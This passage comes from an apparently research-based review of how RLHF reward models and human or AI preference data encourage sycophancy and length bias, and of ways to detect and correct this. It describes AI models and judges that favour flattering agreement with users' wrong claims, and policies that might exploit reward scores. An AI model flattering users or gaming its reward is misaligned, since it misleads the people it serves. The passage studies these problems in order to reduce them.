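Length bias, by contrast, varied between models. The older DeBERTa model favored wordy answers, while several newer ones penalized them and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute the penalty to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. Old and new models in an ensemble would therefore disagree about length, which could expose the bias.

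Fein and colleagues also tried to remove each bias by deleting one direction from the reward model's internal representation. This reduced the biases for length and against hedging, but not the bias toward agreement. Reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones, or had other drawbacks. The result suggests that reward models represent agreement and correctness in overlapping ways.

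*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measured the same bias with open-ended answers. For each prompt containing a user's mistaken view, it used public reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On some prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average, and the share of such prompts was similar across benchmarks and types of reward model.

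### What people reward when they compare answers

A bias that many reward models share could come from the human data. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked three public datasets by having a language model rate how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The ratings matched the majority of three human labelers on 92% of 299 test items.

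The table gives the percentage of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | All claims | Correct factual claims | Wrong moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

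Overall, people favored agreement only modestly, and often when the user was right. Chatbot Arena was an exception, because people there favored agreement even with wrong moral claims. However, some of these categories may contain little more than 100 pairs, which would give a standard error of about 7 points. When the user made a wrong moral claim, annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study diverse values in five countries, slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

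Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human feedback doesn't simply teach models to flatter. But they note that a dataset full of correct claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a broad link between agreement and reward. The reward model would then extrapolate and overrate agreement when a user is wrong, even if every label was correct. They didn't train reward models on the data to test this.

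Length bias appears in specialist comparisons too. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of clinical answers, found that winning answers were systematically longer than losing ones and that preference scores correlated negatively with ratings on safety-critical criteria. A reward model that predicted these choices perfectly would favor answers that were less safe on average.

Checking whether annotators agree may not catch such biases. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that annotators who work under the same conditions may develop the same bias. For example, if tired annotators all choose the longer answer, they will agree despite being biased.

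### What AI judges, written principles and reference answers add

The argument from two gold rewards applies only when the update uses no information beyond the old labels. An AI judge adds information because it was trained on other data about the world and people's preferences. It may correctly flag that the study in the vitamin C answer doesn't exist. Reliable judgements of this kind would make gold reward B more probable than A.

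The judge also has its own biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language-model judges preferred flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Replacing human labels with a judge's would make the data worse on this feature.

The instructions given to a judge also matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy against judges whose grading criteria emphasized a value such as supportiveness or social harmony. For comparison, they trained policies against criteria that emphasized the opposite. A language model wrote the criteria from a request that did not mention sycophancy, yet the criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views".

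After 1,000 steps, policies trained on the emphasized values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for the opposite criteria and 37.9% for a neutral judge. The gap between the emphasized values and the opposite criteria grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3.0 at step 1,000. The team chose the 20 values because they were likely to produce this effect, and 20 randomly chosen values produced gaps in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is.

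Written principles let a developer state a preference that annotators didn't express. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) relabeled Anthropic's human preference pairs with a method that chooses safety rules for each pair. In most cases, reward models trained on the new labels did better on RewardBench's safety tests than those trained on the human labels. Each result is an average over only two random samples of the data.

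However, a judge may not follow the principles. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to rank answers according to Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. They then fitted a reward for each model as a weighted sum of scores on 89 behaviors. The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS.

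Because the weight on sycophancy was visible, the team could change it. Penalizing sycophancy made the trained policies less sensitive to whether a user said they liked or disliked a text. In another test, the team deliberately added gender bias to the preference labels. Policies trained with neural reward models picked up the bias, while those trained with the weighted sum changed little because none of its listed behaviors covered favoring a gender stereotype.

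This restriction is also a weakness, since the weighted sum can't directly reward or penalize a behavior missing from its list. The policies trained only on the best answers from fixed sets, so the experiments don't show whether reinforcement learning would lead them to exploit the scores.

Reference answers, which Cooper used, give the most direct information, but only for tasks where someone knows the result. If the reference is wrong, every correct solution counts as a mistake. When the reference is a complete answer by a stronger model, as in Adversarial Preference Optimization, the reward model can also learn to favor the stronger model's style.

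### A small number of new human labels

The developer can instead ask people to compare a few of the policy's answers. In the vitamin C example, a careful annotator would prefer the answer with the study to the well-explained one 71% of the time under gold reward A and 11% under B. If the developer collects 20 comparisons and concludes that A is correct when the answer with the study wins at least eight, they will be wrong less than once in a thousand times under either gold reward. The annotators have to check whether the study exists, or their labels could repeat the reward model's mistake.

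No published study seems to have directly compared adding a few new human labels with a label-free update of the same reward model. The closest evidence is Dandapanthula and colleagues' trivia experiment, where a small set of true labels corrected the judge when the labeled answers came from near the optimized model, but not when they came from the original one. The labels came from an answer key, and the experiment did not test a label-free update.

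*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) combines many AI labels with a small set of human ones. In one simulation, it flips 40% of the true labels at random to imitate an AI judge, then restores the true labels for 20% of the pairs. The pairs with both labels show how often the judge is wrong.

Random label flips are an easy case, however. If people prefer one answer 75% of the time, flipping 40% of the labels lowers this to 55%, so most labels still favor the same answer. The errors of a judge that favors flattery depend on what the answers contain, and they can reverse the preference. The human-labeled pairs would then have to include enough flattering answers to reveal the bias.

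*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses human labels to choose which pairs an AI should label. It trains a reward model on AI-labeled pairs, tests it on human-verified pairs, and has a language model label unverified pairs similar to the ones the reward model got wrong. The new labels target the reward model's known weaknesses, but they still come from a language model. Fein and colleagues tested three reward models from this project, which still sided with users' wrong answers 24% to 43% of the time.
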